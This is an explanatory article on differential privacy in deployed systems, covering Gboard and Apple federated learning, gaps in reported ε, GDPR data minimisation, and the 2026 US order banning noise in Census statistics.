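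Apple then trained the model on real phones and tested it on about 15 million of them for two weeks. The assistant completed 0.07% more tasks and prompted users to choose between apps 15.6% less often. The paper gives no ε for this training. It attributes the model's improvement mainly to more recent data, so the live test does not show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

Android's Smart Text Selection predicts which words around a tap the user wants to copy. It also recognises certain types of text, such as addresses and phone numbers, according to Google's *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* (2021). Each phone clips its update and adds part of the noise, and the updates are encrypted so that the server sees only their sum. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, report that a small amount of noise, chosen to maintain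 the model's quality, more than halved memorisation in a standard test. Because ε is in the hundreds, the formal guarantee is weak, so the case for this protection depends on such tests.

Google also uses federated learning to improve "Hey Google" detection and suggested replies, according to *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022). Saying that it uses federated learning does not commit a company to any ε.

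A company can also avoid the input leak by running the finished model on the phone. Apple does this with the classifier that labels photographs with categories such as "person" or "sky", so Apple doesn't need to receive the photographs. This requires no blurring or noise, but the model has to fit on a phone. The Gboard models in the 2023 study had between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights.

Apple uses DP to count which kinds of photographs people take at popular places, but these counts are statistics, not a classifier. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains that Apple first tried local DP and found that the noise hid all but the strongest patterns. Apple now combines local noise with encryption that reveals only totals. Google's system for studying how people use generative AI also produces statistics (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics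 and insights into GenAI use*).

### What can a reported ε leave out?

Xu and colleagues state that their ε does not cover tuning or the choice of which model version to release after live tests. For example, if a developer trains 100 private models and releases the one that does best on a certain patient's record, that choice could reveal that the patient was in the data, even though each model meets the guarantee on its own.

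Developers can avoid this leak by tuning on public data. Google chose some of its settings using public posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Developers can also tune privately and include the privacy loss from tuning in the total ε. A method in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) at most doubles the original privacy budget, so ε = 8 would become 16 or less. For Gboard the omission may matter little, since the best settings were much the same for every language.

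A second gap comes from how developers form batches. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes the random sampling described earlier, in which batch sizes vary. Google Research notes that in most systems, developers instead shuffle the records, divide them into equal batches, and report ε as if they had sampled at random. Ertan and van Dijk explain that random sampling is slow when the data does not fit in memory, and that standard software handles batches of varying size poorly.

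Random sampling protects privacy better than shuffling because it can miss a record. If each of 100 steps draws 1% of the records at random, a given record has a 37% chance of never being used. Shuffling uses every record exactly once per pass, so an attacker has less doubt about whether a given record influenced the model. The provable guarantee is therefore weaker, and the true ε can be higher than the reported one.

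Google Research has closed the gap by building a way to do genuine random sampling on large datasets. The Gboard budgets do not have this problem because DP-FTRL does not rely on random sampling. They depend instead on limiting how often each phone takes part.

The privacy unit can also be a period of time. A budget of ε = 1 per user per day could add up to ε = 30 over a month.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised guidelines for judging such claims in March 2025. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database, which DP does not promise. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) arranges the factors a buyer should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software.

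The appendix to the 2023 Gboard paper shows what a full answer to a buyer's questions could look like:

- **Whom do people have to trust?** They have to trust Google to add the noise correctly.
- **What does the guarantee cover?** It covers one training run, including every intermediate version of the model, but no tuning.
- **What is the unit?** It is one device, however much data the device holds.
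- **How did the developer calculate ε?** Google used two published accounting methods and assumed a minimum gap between a phone's contributions.
- **Can outsiders check the code?** Google published the core code and key parts of the federated learning system.

### What does data protection law require?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. California's privacy law requires a business's collection and use of personal data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate". Staab and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that these laws define personal data broadly. Under the GDPR, it can include IP addresses and cookies. Fines for breaking data minimisation rules have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

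Differential privacy does not satisfy these rules by itself. A hospital could collect every patient's income and religion, train its classifier at ε = 1, and still break the rules if it needed neither. Even with local DP, the hospital would need a reason to ask for this information. DP can still count in an organisation's favour as a safeguard, which California's law encourages.

Input restriction is closer to what the rules require, but it is not automatically enough either. Dropping one needless field does not justify the remaining fields, the number of people whose data the hospital collects, or how long it keeps their records. Staab and colleagues warn that many researchers interpret minimisation too narrowly and remove only obviously sensitive facts.

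Neither rule states how much accuracy a field must add to count as necessary. In the test on US census data described earlier, the classifier did not need race or ancestry to predict whether someone had a job, so an organisation would find it hard to justify collecting them for that purpose. A field that raises the accuracy of a cancer diagnosis by half a percentage point is harder to judge. Measuring accuracy can inform that decision, but someone still has to weigh the benefit against the intrusion on privacy.

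The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a trained model itself depends on whether the model is anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued an opinion saying that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant chance that someone could obtain personal data about people in the training set, either by extracting it from the model or through queries. Regulators decide case by case and must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

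The opinion mentions differential privacy as a measure that can help, and resistance to attacks such as membership inference as relevant evidence, but it sets no threshold for ε. A developer with a small, well-documented ε would have strong evidence, while one with an ε in the hundreds would have to rely mostly on attack tests. Leaving some fields out of training would not by itself make a model anonymous.

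Even if the finished model is anonymous, the minimisation rule still applies to the data the hospital used to train it and to each new patient's submission, because both are personal data.

### The US ban on noise in official statistics

The US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June 2026, bans added noise in all statistical products published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The ban covers published statistics, not classifiers. The two agencies must use coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or ranges, where they can, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

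According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers synthetic data and swapping, which exchanges details between records. It does not affect statistics already published, such as those from the 2020 Census, which used DP. Staff may still use other methods in journal articles that carry a disclaimer.

The department gives accuracy as its reason. Under the order, accurate and objective information is a "primary objective" and any use of noise is inconsistent with the department's policies. The Census Bureau says noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had been about to adopt noise but now uses grouping and rounding, which it says allows it to publish more data.

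Critics reply that the ban will make the statistics less useful, less private or both. Desfontaines explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* why the Census Bureau adopted DP. The bureau relied mainly on swapping from 1990 to 2010, but then found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. Among the methods it tried that prevented this, DP kept the statistics most useful, though Desfontaines concedes that they were still less accurate than in 2010.

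Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers also signed, argues that coarsening can fail to hide individual firms. Here is a version of its example with made-up numbers. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, and each has one brewery and one bottling company. To hide the size of each firm, an agency publishes only totals for pairs of firms:

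| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in South Bend | 21 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both publicly owned firms (the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler) | 29 |

The last two totals add up to 61. That sum includes the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the 21 employees in South Bend leaves 40, so the North Bend brewery has 20 employees.

The order would allow the agency to round each total to the nearest ten, which would leave the brewery's size uncertain by up to about seven employees either way. But each published total could then be wrong by up to five, so rounding can introduce errors as large as those from noise. The agency would also have to check whether other published totals narrow the range.

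Dwork and the other signatories also consider the order politically motivated. They quote a think tank that objected to DP because it would hide individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. The Census Act prohibits publishing such information about identifiable people, and the order does not change that law.

In PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five data and population organisations oppose the order. One of them, the Association of Public Data Users, says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the order has indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a major source of local data. The Census Bureau says the survey will change over gradually, by 2029.

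The Census Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of the data, especially for small areas and population groups. It plans to publish a demonstration dataset in mid-2027 so the public can judge the effect before the 2030 Census.
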